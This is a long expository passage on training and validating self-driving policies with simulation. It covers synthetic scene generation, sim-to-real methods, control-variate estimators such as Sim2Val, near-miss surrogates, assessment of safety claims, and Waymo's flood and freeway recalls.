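*SIMSCALE* (Tian, Li and colleagues, 2025) generated situations that human drivers rarely get into, such as drifting off-centre or coming too close to another car. The team took about 100,000 recorded scenes and shifted the car's path by up to 20 metres lengthwise and 2 metres sideways, while other cars reacted according to the Intelligent Driver Model. An expert program drove on from the new position, and Gaussian splatting rendered the camera images.

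The researchers compared two experts. One steered back to where the human driver had ended up, and the other was PDM, the rule-based planner. PDM usually gave better training data because its paths were more varied. GTRS-Dense, a planner that picks from a fixed list of paths, could also be trained without an expert, using a score for each path. The smaller version of GTRS-Dense scored 46.9 overall on the hard test when trained this way, compared with 46.1 when trained on PDM's paths.

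The table compares planners trained on real data alone with the same planners trained on real and simulated data. Scores are out of 100.

| Planner | Hard scenes, real images (244) | Hard scenes, rendered images (4,164) | Broad set of real scenes (12,146) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LTF | 61.3 → 66.3 | 39.2 → 44.8 | 81.5 → 84.4 |
| DiffusionDrive | 66.7 → 67.5 | 40.5 → 46.8 | 84.2 → 85.9 |
| GTRS-Dense, smaller | 67.1 → 72.4 | 55.8 → 63.4 | 82.3 → 84.6 |
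| GTRS-Dense, larger | 70.4 → 72.5 | 58.5 → 65.4 | 84.0 → 84.8 |

Every planner improved on every test, including the two that used real images, but each gained more on the rendered hard scenes than on the real ones. Some of the extra gain may come from familiarity with rendered images, since Gaussian splatting produced both the training and the test scenes. Even in the tests with real images, a simulator scored the planned path, and no car drove it on a road.

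### Four ways to reduce the sim-to-real gap

More generated scenes don't help if the simulator computes the wrong consequences. Engineers can correct the simulator's errors or train the policy to tolerate them.

| Method | Gap it addresses | What it cannot add |
|---|---|---|
| System identification | Wrong values for known properties, such as brake delay | A mechanism that the simulator lacks |
| Domain randomisation | Uncertainty that remains after measurement | Conditions outside the chosen range or model |
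| Learned correction model | Differences between simulated and recorded motion | Reliable corrections far from the recorded motion |
| Perception adaptation | Differences between simulated and real images | Responses to things that the planner never met in training |

System identification means choosing the simulator's settings so that it reproduces real measurements. This requires enough measurements that only one combination of settings fits them all. A car that stops from 12 metres per second in 21.6 metres might have a delay of 0.8 seconds and a deceleration of 6 metres per second squared, or a delay of 1 second and a deceleration of 7.5. A second test at 20 metres per second would show which pair is correct, because the car would stop in 49.3 metres with the first pair and 46.7 with the second.

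*Physical AI* (2026), a monograph from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, gives an example of a mechanism missing from a simulator. A robot opens drawers easily in simulation but stalls on certain office drawers, because the real ones have a soft-close damper that the simulator leaves out. Engineers have to add the damper to the model before they can measure how strong it is, and they only know to look for it because the real robot failed.

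Domain randomisation, which made the Tartu policies tolerate varied vehicle responses, trains a policy for the best average result over a range of settings. Settings that go together in reality should vary together, so simulated rain should reduce tyre grip as well as change the images. Very wide ranges tend to produce overly cautious policies, because a policy that can't tell ice from dry asphalt has to drive as if there might always be ice.

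A learned correction model is a network that adjusts the simulation to match recordings. In one system described in *Physical AI*, researchers recorded a humanoid robot's movements and trained a network to alter each simulated action until the simulated body moved like the real one. They then retrained the policy in the corrected simulator. The robot followed agile movements more accurately than it did with system identification or domain randomisation. For a car, however, recordings of normal braking would give the network no data on how the car skids.

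In a study of robots pushing objects, also described in the monograph, adding simulated data made the robots succeed two to seven times as often when real data were scarce. Making the physics more accurate helped more than improving the images, and the gains levelled off unless the researchers also added real data.

### Self-play with camera images

*Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (Rowe, Girgis and colleagues, 2026) focuses on adapting self-play to camera input. Self-play policies such as Gigaflow's receive exact object positions, while many newer driving systems plan directly from camera images. Training a large image network by reinforcement learning would take too many steps, so the researchers first trained a small teacher model on object positions for 25 billion steps, using their own version of Gigaflow's method.

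They then trained the image-based student by self-play DAgger (dataset aggregation). Copies of the student drove all the vehicles in Gigapixel, a fast simulator that draws road users as plain boxes. Wherever a student ended up, the teacher provided the path it would have taken from there.

DAgger has the student do the driving so that it also trains on the situations that follow its own mistakes. Suppose a policy that only imitates recordings makes a mistake with probability ε at each step. One early mistake can put it in a situation the recordings don't cover, where it may go wrong for the rest of the run. Over T steps, the expected harm can therefore grow in proportion to εT². With DAgger, under suitable assumptions, it grows only in proportion to T.

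To adapt the student to real cameras, Rowe and colleagues paired real images with box drawings of the same scenes. They froze the planning part of the network and retrained the perception part until the two images in each pair produced similar internal features. Without the feature matching, the simpler student's score on the main test fell from 33.2 to 18.5, and to 15.8 when they also let the planning part change.

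That test was HUGSIM, a closed-loop simulator built from reconstructed real scenes. The baselines used the same network design, DrivoR, and were trained to imitate human drivers. With self-play, the version that outputs a single path improved from 20.7 to 33.2, and the version that chooses among 64 paths improved from 35.7 to 38.5. On SimScale's hard test, which mixes real and rendered scenes, they gained 4.0 and 1.8 points. None of these tests took place on a road.

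In the most hostile HUGSIM scenes, the self-play version with 64 paths scored only 21.6, against 32.5 for imitation. Rowe and colleagues explain that the imitating policy tends to drive fast and so outruns cars that try to hit it, while the self-play policy gives way and gets stuck. Collision speeds across the whole test support this explanation, averaging 5.27 metres per second for the imitating policy and 1.95 for the self-play policy. Gigapixel's boxes also can't represent debris, weather or lighting. Although adaptation can make a real lorry look familiar to the planner, it can't teach the planner what to do about a loose tyre on the road.

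### When synthetic data makes driving worse

Rowe and colleagues also trained the 64-path version of DrivoR on real data plus SimScale's. This raised its score on SimScale's hard test from 48.3 to 54.7. On HUGSIM, the average rose from 35.7 to 38.1, but the results at each difficulty level were much less encouraging:

| HUGSIM scenes | Without SimScale data | With SimScale data |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 73.3 | 64.8 |
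| Medium | 34.6 | 50.3 |
| Hard | 18.8 | 16.8 |
| Extreme | 32.5 | 25.8 |

In the average across levels, the large gain in the medium scenes hides losses at the other three levels, including the easy scenes, which are closest to ordinary driving. The policy also completed less of its routes on average, 46.4% compared with 49.8%. Some of these differences may be chance variation between training runs, but they are a good reason not to rely on the average across levels.

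Tian and colleagues found that LTF's score began to fall once there was as much simulated data as real data, while DiffusionDrive's kept rising. They attribute LTF's decline to the variety of correct answers. If one example passes an obstacle on the left and another passes it on the right, a planner that outputs a single average path may learn to drive straight at the obstacle. DiffusionDrive can represent both options. However, one of its comfort scores in the rendered hard scenes fell from 72.8 to 31.9, which they attribute to their rule-based expert.

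Training on one rare skill can also make it harder to learn another. In the flywheel study, AutoVLA stopped before the line at stop signs in 89.7% of cases when its stop-sign training started from the original model, but in only 59.9% when it had already trained on hidden pedestrians.

Choosing the training mixture by its measured effect on the policy is safer than adding all the available data. In *Closed Loop Dynamic Driving Data Mixture for Real-Synthetic Co-Training*, Ruan, Liu and colleagues (2026) sort scenes into clusters, test the policy on each cluster and use the results to decide which synthetic scenes to add. They build each new mixture from the best one so far, so a bad choice doesn't carry over. The mixture also needs both safety-oriented and efficiency-oriented scenes. In *RAD-2* (2026), training on only one kind made the policy worse at the other goal.

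Performance on ordinary driving needs to be tested separately. *Collision Snapshot Guided Time-Reversed Safety-Critical Scenario Generation* (2026) reports results on 200 randomly chosen recorded scenes separately from results on high-risk scenes. A driving company could also usefully count hard stops per thousand miles of ordinary recorded driving.

### Learned concepts and memorised scenarios

A policy can pass a test of generated failures by memorising what the generator produces. After retraining on SPHINX's scenes, one driving system's success rate on such a test rose from 31% to 88%. But Do and colleagues built the test by pooling scenes from SPHINX and the two methods they compared it with, so the result is weak evidence of how the system would handle dangers that none of the three would generate.

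*Fail2Drive* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2026) tests for this problem in the CARLA simulator with 100 pairs of short routes. One route in each pair contains a standard CARLA hazard of the kind the tested policies had trained on. The other has the same road, traffic and destination but changes one thing, such as replacing a pedestrian with a deer. If a policy passes the first route and fails the second, the change is very likely the reason. A rule-based expert with access to the simulator's exact state succeeded on 95.3% of the changed routes, so nearly all of them can be solved.

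On average, seven learned policies succeeded 22.8% less often on the changed routes. Some evidently relied on a single familiar object. PlanT 2.0, which receives exact object positions, got a perfect score driving around roadworks but scored zero when the researchers removed the traffic cones and left the large warning sign. TransFuser++'s score on roadworks fell from 33 to zero without the main warning sign. SimLingo's score fell from 98.5 to 19.7 when pedestrians walked along its lane, and it hit them in 87% of runs.

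When the researchers changed the appearance of something the car should slow or stop for, the four strongest policies lost an average of only 7.2% of their score, compared with 53.6% when the situation called for unfamiliar behaviour, such as waiting at a fully blocked road. The policies therefore seem to have learned something general about slowing for objects ahead.

Fail2Drive also includes harmless changes, which show when a driving model reacts needlessly. For example, PlanT 2.0 swerved widely around a mailbox on the centre line even though the mailbox wasn't in its way, apparently because small objects in that position resembled the cones at roadworks.

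The change within each pair is usually given as a percentage, which *BLUE* (2026) writes as

100 × (M_changed − M_standard) / M_standard,

where M is the score or success rate. This figure can flatter a weak policy. TCP, an older system, lost 19.7% of its success rate and SimLingo lost 30.6%, yet SimLingo still succeeded on 55.0% of the changed routes and TCP on 31.4%. Developers should therefore report both the change and the success rate itself.

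Gerstenecker and colleagues limit their conclusions to simulation, but developers could build similar test sets for a test track. If a policy has trained on adults stepping out from behind vans, developers could test it with a child-sized dummy emerging from behind a hedge, then with an adult dummy emerging from behind a van, and finally with the van and the hedge but no dummy. A policy that stops for the adult but not for the child has probably learned only the training scene. If it also brakes hard for the van when there is no dummy, it has learned to brake for vans.

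## Combining simulated and real tests in one estimate

A developer with 200 track tests and a fast simulator can combine them to estimate how the real car performs. The track tests correct the simulator's errors, and the simulations reduce the chance error from having only 200 real tests. This works well when simulated and real results are correlated, which is hard to check for rare failures.

### Why more simulation leaves the bias

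Suppose the real car fails in 5% of the scenarios it will meet, while the simulated car fails in 3%. The two-percentage-point difference is the simulator's bias. After a million simulated runs, the 95% interval for the failure rate is 2.97% to 3.03%, which is very narrow but centered two points below the real rate.

The average of real test results has chance error but no such bias. Its standard error after n tests is √(0.05 × 0.95/n), which falls to two percentage points at about n = 119. So in this example, 119 real tests are about as accurate as unlimited simulation.

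Measuring a simulator's bias takes many real tests. In a worked example from *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (2025), 500 road scenarios produce 17 near misses (3.4%), and 2,000 runs in an improved simulator produce 58 (2.9%). The rates differ by only half a percentage point, but with samples of this size the simulator's rate could be anywhere from about two percentage points too low to about one too high.

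Developers can also tune a simulator until its totals match real records. Liu and colleagues at Michigan did this because simulated traffic that reproduces ordinary driving can still produce dangerous events at the wrong rate. They scaled the probability of each type of human error until the simulated crashes matched the recorded ones. The simulator's close match with Michigan's crash records, described earlier, is therefore at least partly a result of this tuning.

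### The Sim2Val estimator

A control variate is a cheap measurement, correlated with an expensive one, that reduces the uncertainty of an estimate. Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Sim2Val*, use simulator results in this way. They run n scenarios both in reality and in simulation, and k further scenarios in simulation only. If Fᵢ is the real result of a paired scenario, Gᵢ its simulated result and G′ⱼ the result of an extra simulation, the estimate of the real average is

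μ̂ = (1/n) Σᵢ (Fᵢ − βGᵢ) + (1/k) Σⱼ βG′ⱼ.

Suppose the closest distance between the car and any other vehicle averages 9.0 metres in 200 real tests, 8.0 metres in the simulated versions of those tests, and 8.5 metres in 10,000 further simulations. The 200 scenarios appear to have been half a metre tighter than usual by chance, so the real average needs raising. With β = 0.9, the estimate is 9.0 − 0.9 × 8.0 + 0.9 × 8.5 = 9.45 metres.

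If the simulator makes every distance a metre too short, the error affects both simulated averages and cancels. More generally, for any β fixed in advance, the estimate has the correct expected value however biased the simulator is. This depends on drawing both the paired and the extra scenarios at random from the situations the car will meet. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that test teams often collect interesting or dangerous scenarios instead. If a team picks its 200 track tests for difficulty but draws the extra simulations from ordinary traffic, the two simulated averages differ partly because the scenarios differ, and the simulator's error may no longer cancel.

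The coefficient β determines how much of the simulated difference to apply. For a given β, the variance of the estimate is

Var(F)/n − 2β Cov(F, G)/n + β² Var(G)(1/n + 1/k).

The first term is the variance from real tests alone, the second is the gain from correlation, and the third is the noise that the simulations add. The total is smallest when β = (k/(k + n)) × Cov(F, G)/Var(G), which gives

Var(μ̂) = (1/n)(1 − kρ²/(k + n)) Var(F),

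where ρ is the correlation between real and simulated results. The table uses this formula to convert 200 paired tests into the number of real tests that would give the same precision without a simulator.

| Correlation | Worth with 10,000 extra simulations | Worth with unlimited simulations |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 219 real tests | 220 |
| 0.5 | 265 | 267 |
| 0.7 | 385 | 392 |
| 0.9 | 971 | 1,053 |

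Making the simulator more accurate helps far more than running more simulations. Raising the correlation between simulated and real results from 0.7 to 0.9 adds as much precision as nearly 600 more real tests, while going from 10,000 simulations to an unlimited number adds at most 82 tests' worth. *Betting for Sim-to-Real Performance Evaluation* (Mahboob, Chen and Weng, 2026) similarly observes that abundant simulation has not brought proportional gains in estimates of real performance.

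Logs from an earlier version of the software can also be used in place of simulated results. This could be useful after an update, if the old and new versions behave alike in most scenarios.

### Results on cars and robots

Luo and colleagues tested the method on an automated car with a neural reconstruction simulator. They had 138 paired events and 781 extra simulations for intersections, and 75 paired events and 423 extra simulations for curved roads. They measured the distance to the nearest vehicle and the car's average deviation from the lane centre. Correlations were above 0.9, and the variance of the estimates fell by 69.5% to 82.9%. The largest reduction, for distance at intersections, makes the confidence interval about 59% narrower.

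For that measure, they calculate from the two variances they measured that matching the precision of the 138 pairs without a simulator would take 807 real samples. Their formula gives about 870 with the stated correlation of 0.995, so the exact saving in real samples is uncertain, but it is close to sixfold either way.

The test design probably raised the correlation. Each simulation replayed two seconds of the real recording and then ran for only eight more, so a crowded junction would tend to give short distances in both versions. Over a longer drive, small differences would have time to build up, and the correlation might be much lower.

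Results for a four-legged robot were much weaker. Luo and colleagues commanded it to move at various velocities for two seconds and measured how far it departed from each command. They ran 200 paired tests and 400 extra simulations. The correlation between simulated and real results was only 0.07, and the variance of the estimate fell by 0.3%.

They then used 50 of the pairs to train a small network that predicted the real error from the simulated error and the command. This raised the correlation to 0.62 but left only 150 pairs for the estimate. Training on 40 pairs worked best, reducing the variance by about 6%. Luo and colleagues write that achieving this without simulation would have taken 38% more real tests, but the variances they report imply only about 6% more. The 38% figure seems to leave out the pairs used for training. Because the network also received the command, much of the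 improvement may have come from that rather than from the simulator.

*Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (Badithela, Snyder and colleagues, 2025) used a similar estimator with β fixed at 1. A robot arm picked up objects in 60 paired trials, with hundreds or thousands of extra simulations. The method needed over 25% fewer real trials when the correlation was 0.72, over 20% fewer when it was 0.59, and no fewer when it was about −0.05. When β is fixed at 1 and simulated and real results have equal variance, simulation helps only if the correlation is above 0.5, because otherwise the difference F − G varies at least as much as F does.

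These savings are smaller than the variance formula suggests, partly because Badithela and colleagues use confidence intervals with guaranteed coverage in small samples. Sim2Val's intervals rely on a variance estimated from the pairs, and this estimate can be too low when there are few pairs. Badithela and colleagues tested such intervals with one simulator standing in for the real system, and found that the intervals missed the true average more often as more simulations were added. A developer with only a few dozen pairs should therefore prefer the wider interval with guaranteed coverage.

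### Why the method weakens for rare failures

All these experiments estimated averages of measurements such as distance, tracking error or partial success at a task, but a safety claim usually needs the probability of a yes-or-no failure. Luo and colleagues leave tail metrics, which describe the rare worst outcomes, to future work.

Iyanda and Arief (2026), in *Learned Control Variates for Rare Grid-Outage Estimation at Electric Vehicle Charging Stations*, worked out how much a yes-or-no prediction can help. Let P be the probability of a real failure, τ the share of real failures that the simulator predicts, φ the share of real passes that it wrongly marks as failures, and γ the share of all cases that it marks as failures. Then

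ρ² = (τ − φ)² P(1 − P)/(γ(1 − γ)).

In the invented table of 100 paired verdicts, the simulator correctly predicted 12 of the 16 real failures and wrongly predicted failure for 8 of the 84 real passes. The squared correlation between simulated and real verdicts is therefore ρ² = 0.36, so 200 real tests combined with unlimited simulations would estimate the failure rate as precisely as about 312 real tests alone.

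Suppose real failures occur once in 10,000 tests, while the simulator still catches three-quarters of them and raises a false alarm in 9.5% of passes. Nearly every simulated failure is now a false alarm, ρ² falls to 0.0005, and the simulations barely improve this estimate. As failures become rarer, ρ² approaches τ multiplied by the share of simulated failures that are real. Keeping that share at 60%, as in the table, would require a simulator that raises only one false alarm in 20,000 passes.

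A more basic difficulty is that the correlation is hard to measure when failures are rare. With 200 paired tests and a failure rate of one in 10,000, there is a 98% chance that no real test fails. Every Fᵢ is then zero, so the measured covariance and β are zero, and the formula gives a failure rate of zero with no uncertainty. By the rule of three, the true rate could be as high as 1.5%. Fixing β at 1 doesn't solve this, because if none of the 200 simulated versions fails either, the estimate is just the failure rate in the extra simulations, including any bias.

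Iyanda and Arief found that a control variate can increase the variance when only about two failures have been observed, and that about 20 failures are needed for reliable intervals. If one real test in 10,000 fails, a developer would need to run about 200,000 to observe 20 failures.

In their own tests, the predictor removed about 60% of the variance even when the probability of an outage was one in a million. But the system they were testing was itself a simulator of a power line, so they could run it until enough outages occurred. They also trained the predictor on deliberately extreme days. When trained on ordinary days, the same predictor removed 34% of the variance at one outage in 1,000 days and none at one in 100,000.

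### Near misses as substitutes for crashes

Every test has a closest distance or a shortest time to collision, so developers can use near misses to measure the correlation between simulated and real results even if no real test ends in a crash. How much they can learn about crashes this way depends on how well near misses predict crashes.

The evidence from human driving is mixed. Guo, Klauer and colleagues (2010), in *Task 3-Evaluating the Relationship Between Near-Crashes and Crashes*, analysed the 100-Car study, which recorded people's everyday driving. How often a factor contributed to crashes was strongly related to how often it contributed to near-crashes. But risk estimates that combined the two kinds of event were consistently too low. Guo and colleagues still considered near-crashes useful when a study has too few crashes.

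Jonasson's *Internal validation of near-crashes in naturalistic driving studies* found a severe discrepancy between near-crashes and rear-end crashes in the same data. Later work at Virginia Tech, *Re-evaluating the Use of Near-Crashes as Surrogates for Crashes*, supports using near-crashes of high and moderate severity.

With much more data, the link is clear but its strength varies. *From Lagging to Leading* (Li, Shahane and colleagues, 2026) compared hard braking recorded through Google's Android Auto with ten years of police-reported crashes on individual stretches of road. In both states studied, stretches with more hard braking had more crashes per mile, after allowing for road type and other features. The coefficient for hard braking was 0.23 in Virginia and 0.02 in California. If the model uses natural logarithms, doubling the rate of hard braking is associated with about 17% more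 crashes in Virginia but only 1.4% more in California. A developer who applied the Virginia relationship to California would greatly overestimate how much crash rates differ between roads with different rates of hard braking.

Extreme value theory can turn near misses into an estimated crash rate. Analysts take all encounters with a time to collision below some threshold u, fit a curve to how quickly they become rarer towards zero, and extend it to zero, where a crash occurs. With the usual curve, the generalised Pareto distribution, the probability that a near miss is a crash is

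(1 + ξu/σ)^(−1/ξ),

where σ sets the scale and ξ the shape of the tail. *Improving Crash Frequency Prediction from Simulated Traffic Conflicts* (2026) cites evidence that such methods predict crash frequency better than regression does. *From Roadside Sensing to Risk-Informed Safety Control* (2026) describes a study that applied them to data from automated vehicles' sensors in San Francisco, Phoenix and Los Angeles.

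The result can be very sensitive to ξ. If u is 1.5 seconds and σ is 0.2 seconds, then ξ = 0.1 means about one near miss in 270 is a crash, while ξ = −0.1 means about one in a million. With 100 near misses, the standard error of ξ is about 0.1, which is too large to tell these two values apart.

Automated cars may also fail in ways that produce few near misses of the usual kind. A car that never detects a pedestrian does not brake hard, so a count of hard braking leaves out these encounters. Waymo's cars could illegally pass a stopped school bus with plenty of room on every side. Near misses are still useful for comparing roads or software versions and for deciding where to test, but developers should not convert them into a crash rate without checking the conversion against crashes involving the same kind of system.

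### Choosing which real tests to run

A cheaper system can also guide the choice of real tests. In *Coverage Aware Active Evaluation for Failure Discovery with Paired Systems*, Parashar, Luo and colleagues (2026) start with a few random tests of the target system and train a model to predict its results. In each round, they pick the candidate scenarios that differ most from those already tested. For each one, they estimate the severity of the outcome by applying the Sim2Val formula only to similar scenarios. They then cluster the scenarios with high predicted severity, test one from each cluster, and retrain the model.

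Because the real result of an untested scenario is unknown, the formula uses the model's predictions in place of Fᵢ. Parashar and colleagues acknowledge that the formula therefore cannot correct the model's errors.

They report finding up to twice as many failures as random sampling and other selection methods. The benefit of the cheap system again depended on the correlation between the two systems. In the next table, coverage measures how different the failures found are from each other.

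| Task | Local correlation | Tests that failed, with and without the cheap system | Coverage, with and without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning in nuPlan | about 0.15 | 32% and 35% | 0.98 and 0.95 |
| Detecting vehicles in KITTI images | about 0.5 | 24% and 14% | 0.78 and 0.79 |

In nuPlan, both systems were simulations, and the method found slightly more failures without the one that was easier to test, though they were less varied. In KITTI, the system that was easier to test used synthetic copies of real street images, and including it clearly helped. Without the steps that spread out the tests, 32% of the KITTI tests failed, but coverage fell to 0.48, so the method had found more failures of fewer kinds.

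The only task with physical tests used a four-legged robot. Of the new method's 30 tests, ten of which were random, 60% were failures, compared with 50% for a competing method called BAMS. Severe failures made up 20% of the new method's tests, while BAMS found none. Parashar and colleagues repeated this comparison only twice. They explain that at high commanded speeds the robot approached the cardboard boxes around the test area and its obstacle avoidance stopped it. A larger room would probably have removed some of these failures.

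As with the staged school-bus encounters, the 60% is not an estimate of the real failure rate. *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* (Moss, Kochenderfer and colleagues, 2023) also directs tests towards likely failures, as well as towards uncertain regions and the boundary between passing and failing, but then estimates the failure probability by importance sampling on a fitted model of the system. This estimate can be wrong wherever the model is wrong, including in any failure region that the tests missed.

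### Allocating 200 real tests

Suppose a developer can afford 200 real tests, each costing as much as 1,000 simulations, and wants both an estimate of performance and a list of failures to fix.

1. Before testing, write down the safety requirement, the measurements and the distribution of scenarios. Set aside 150 tests for scenarios drawn at random from that distribution and 50 for a directed search. Compared with using all 200 for the estimate, this widens its confidence interval by about 15%.

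2. Run 40 of the random scenarios in both settings and calculate the correlation for each measurement. Repeating each simulation with slightly different starting conditions and averaging the results, as Badithela and colleagues did, makes the comparison less noisy. Forty pairs give only a rough answer. An observed correlation of 0.6 has a 95% interval from about 0.35 to 0.77.

3. Use the correlation to decide how much to simulate. Iyanda and Arief show that the best number of simulations per real test is √(cρ²/(1 − ρ²)), where c is the cost of a real test divided by that of a simulation. With c = 1,000, this is about 24 for a correlation of 0.6 and 65 for 0.9, or roughly 3,600 and 9,800 simulations for the 150 random tests. If the correlation is below 0.3, simulation reduces the variance by less than a tenth, and the money is better spent on finding out what is wrong with the simulator.

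4. Run the other 110 random scenarios and calculate the combined estimate for measurements such as distance. Do the same for the failure rate only if at least 20 or so of the real tests failed. Otherwise, calculate the failure rate and its upper limit from the real tests alone. If none of the 150 failed, the limit is 2%.

5. Spend the other 50 tests in small batches on varied scenarios that the simulator and the earlier results suggest are dangerous, plus a few that the simulated car passed comfortably. Leave these results out of the failure rate unless you can weight them by each scenario's chance of selection. A failure found in this search doesn't overturn the 2% limit, but it does prove that the true rate is above zero.

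## Judging a safety claim and checking it against failures in service

Developers can simulate far more miles than they can drive, so they may report failure rates thousands of times lower than any limit their real tests support. If a company claims that its car has one failure in a billion simulated miles, the assessor should ask which failure the company counted, what conditions and disturbance model it used, which real tests validated the result, and what remains untested.

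### One failure in a billion simulated miles

Suppose the company counted only collisions that injured somebody and that its own engineers judged to be the car's fault. That count would leave out failures such as driving past a stopped school bus, and it would depend heavily on the engineers' judgment. Gigaflow's developers blamed their policy for only five of its 187 Waymax collisions, so counting every collision would have given a rate about 37 times as high. The sample is also small. Even with a perfect simulator, one failure in a billion miles gives a 95% upper confidence limit of about 4.7 failures per billion miles.

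The conditions include the software version, roads, weather, speeds and the number of different situations the miles contain. The company might have run 100,000 different one-mile scenes 10,000 times each. Suppose one real mile in 100,000 has a road layout that the car always gets wrong. There is a 37% chance that none of the scenes contains this layout, in which case repeating them would never reveal the problem. The true rate would still be at least 10,000 failures per billion miles.

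The disturbance model may be based on much less driving than the headline figure. If the company fitted its simulated traffic to 2 million recorded miles, an event that happens once in 10 million miles is probably missing from the recordings, although it would occur about 100 times in a billion miles. Its frequency in the simulator then depends on what the modellers assumed. The assessor should ask for the failure rate under several models that fit the recordings about equally well. If the rates range from one to 40 per billion miles, the company can't defend a claim of one.

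Suppose the company took 300 pedestrian encounters that the car had passed in simulation and restaged them on a track, and the real car passed them all. By the rule of three, the real car could still fail up to 1% of the encounters it passes in simulation. If the car has such an encounter every 1,000 miles, it has a million of them in a billion miles, and failing 1% would mean 10,000 failures. The track tests therefore support a limit 10,000 times weaker than the claim. Supporting the claim itself would take 3 million track runs without a failure, so the company has to give other reasons for trusting its simulator.

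The untested remainder can easily dominate the total. If the simulation covers a share c of real miles, the overall failure rate is

R = c × R_tested + (1 − c) × R_untested.

If c is 99.9%, the tested rate is one per billion miles and the untested rate is one per 10,000 miles, then R is about 101 per billion miles. Nearly all the risk comes from the 0.1% of driving that takes place in untested conditions. The company can reduce it by testing and improving the car in those conditions, or by keeping the car out of them.

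After these questions, the company might be left with a claim about one software version on dry city streets in daylight. The claim would include a range of simulated injury rates, the track results for one kind of pedestrian encounter, and a list of untested conditions such as rain and roadworks. An assessor can check this claim, though it is much less impressive than a claim of one in a billion.

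### What vehicle rules require of a simulator

The UN's vehicle-regulation forum, WP.29, has issued guidelines called the New Assessment/Test Method for validating automated driving. They combine simulation with track tests, road tests, an audit of the manufacturer's safety processes and monitoring in service. Before simulation counts as evidence, the manufacturer must show what the simulator can do, how accurately it reproduces physical data, whether its code and data are sound, whether its users are properly trained, and whether it suits the purpose.

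EU Regulation 2022/1426, which governs approval of fully automated vehicles, made this credibility assessment a legal requirement. The manufacturer must document the simulator's assumptions and limits, compare its output with real measurements and describe the remaining uncertainty. The regulation sets no single accuracy threshold for every use, which is sensible but leaves a lot to the assessor's judgement. Lambertenghi and colleagues point out that adding real equipment or recordings to a simulation does not by itself establish that simulated and physical tests lead to the same verdict.

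Euro NCAP, the European crash-rating programme, has a more concrete procedure for virtual tests of how well a car protects its occupants. The carmaker first simulates crashes that a laboratory also carries out physically. If the simulated dummy's sensor readings match the real ones closely enough, further simulated crashes can count towards the rating. This is a good way to validate a simulator, but a crash test lasts a fraction of a second and involves no decisions by other drivers, so a match is not evidence that simulated traffic behaves realistically.

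The United States does not require equivalent federal approval before a driving system enters service. Manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and NHTSA can require a recall if a safety defect emerges. American recall documents are therefore a useful public record of what earlier testing missed.

### The flooded road in San Antonio

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded 40 mph road in San Antonio. According to Waymo's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water that it might be unable to cross and drove on at reduced speed. The flood swept it away, as FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo software recall issued after vehicle swept away by Texas floodwaters* reports. Four days later, Waymo's safety board decided to recall 3,791 vehicles.

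In February, Waymo had shown a simulated flooded cul-de-sac when it presented the Waymo World Model. It is not publicly known whether Waymo used such scenes to train or test the software that was driving in April, so we can't conclude that simulated floods had failed to prepare the car for a real one.

The car detected the water but did not stop, so more realistic images of floods might not have helped. The recall covers only faster roads, so a car could behave correctly in a flooded cul-de-sac and still have this defect. Stopping in traffic on a faster road carries its own risk. The software may have been accounting for that risk, but this is a guess, because the recall report leaves the cause blank. A test for the defect would need to be closed-loop, on a fast road, with water deep enough that the car should stop.

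After the event, Waymo reviewed flooded-road scenarios and found something to improve, according to KTRK's *Waymo recalls over 3,500 vehicles after robotaxi entered flooded Texas road* (2026). As an interim remedy, Waymo used weather controls and map changes to keep cars away from fast roads that might flood. In the formula above, these restrictions reduce 1 − c without changing R_untested, so they protect passengers only as well as Waymo can predict floods.

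NHTSA's letter of 11 May, *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026), lists the permanent remedy as still under development and requires Waymo to describe it in an amended report. This appears to be the latest public document on the remedy, so there seems to be no public evidence that the cars now stop for deep water on fast roads.

### The closed freeway lanes

Waymo's June recall of 3,871 vehicles concerned closed construction zones on freeways. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) describes 13 events. In six of them, on 11 and 19 April, cars in Phoenix drove past ramp-closure signs into planned roadworks. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it introduced measures to improve how the cars recognised and responded to closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes under construction. The software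 failed to recognise the roadworks, wrongly prioritised avoiding other hazards, or did both.

Waymo restricted freeway driving again and developed a software fix meant to recognise roadworks better, give them more priority and slow the car when it might be inside them. Freeway trips began to resume on 25 June, and the fix had reached every driverless vehicle by 29 June.

The problem came back in the autumn. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reports eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November, none with a collision or injury. California barred Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways on 11 November, and Waymo suspended freeway service in other states. It then filed a new recall covering 4,488 vehicles. At the end of November, Waymo was still working on the permanent remedy and keeping its cars off freeways.

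If no such incidents occurred between late June and the end of September, Waymo had about three months of evidence that the June remedy worked. That evidence is weaker than it sounds, because cars with identical software that meet the same cones are not independent tests. The 13 spring events fell on only three dates, which suggests that several cars made the same mistake at the same closures. The number of different closures therefore matters more than the number of cars or miles.

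California has banned Waymo's autonomous vehicles from state freeways until the company demonstrates "effective corrective actions", according to The Straits Times' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*. The ban also covers testing driverless cars on those freeways, so much of the evidence will have to come from simulation and closed tracks. Officials will have to decide how far to trust that evidence.

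The school-bus remedy is also still in question. In response to NHTSA's inquiry in November, Waymo said it had received no citations since March, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times. This is encouraging, but the period includes the summer holidays, and a violation leads to a citation only if someone notices it.

### The crash record and its critics

Despite these recalls, Waymo reports 95% fewer crashes involving serious injury or death over 271.3 million driverless miles in five urban areas than average human drivers would have had over the same distance there. That is 55 fewer crashes, which implies about 58 expected crashes and three actual ones. With only three crashes, chance alone means the true reduction could be anywhere from about 85% to 99%.

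Waymo reports an 82% reduction in injury crashes of any severity, or 841 fewer crashes. That implies roughly 185 actual crashes against 1,026 expected, so this estimate is less sensitive to chance. The comparison counts crashes regardless of who was at fault, so it does not rely on Waymo to judge its own system.

The choice of human benchmark still matters. An earlier version of Waymo's analysis used human crash rates for surface streets, which would not be a suitable benchmark for freeways. Quartz (2026) reports that analysts worry the data cover only urban roads that Waymo mapped in advance.

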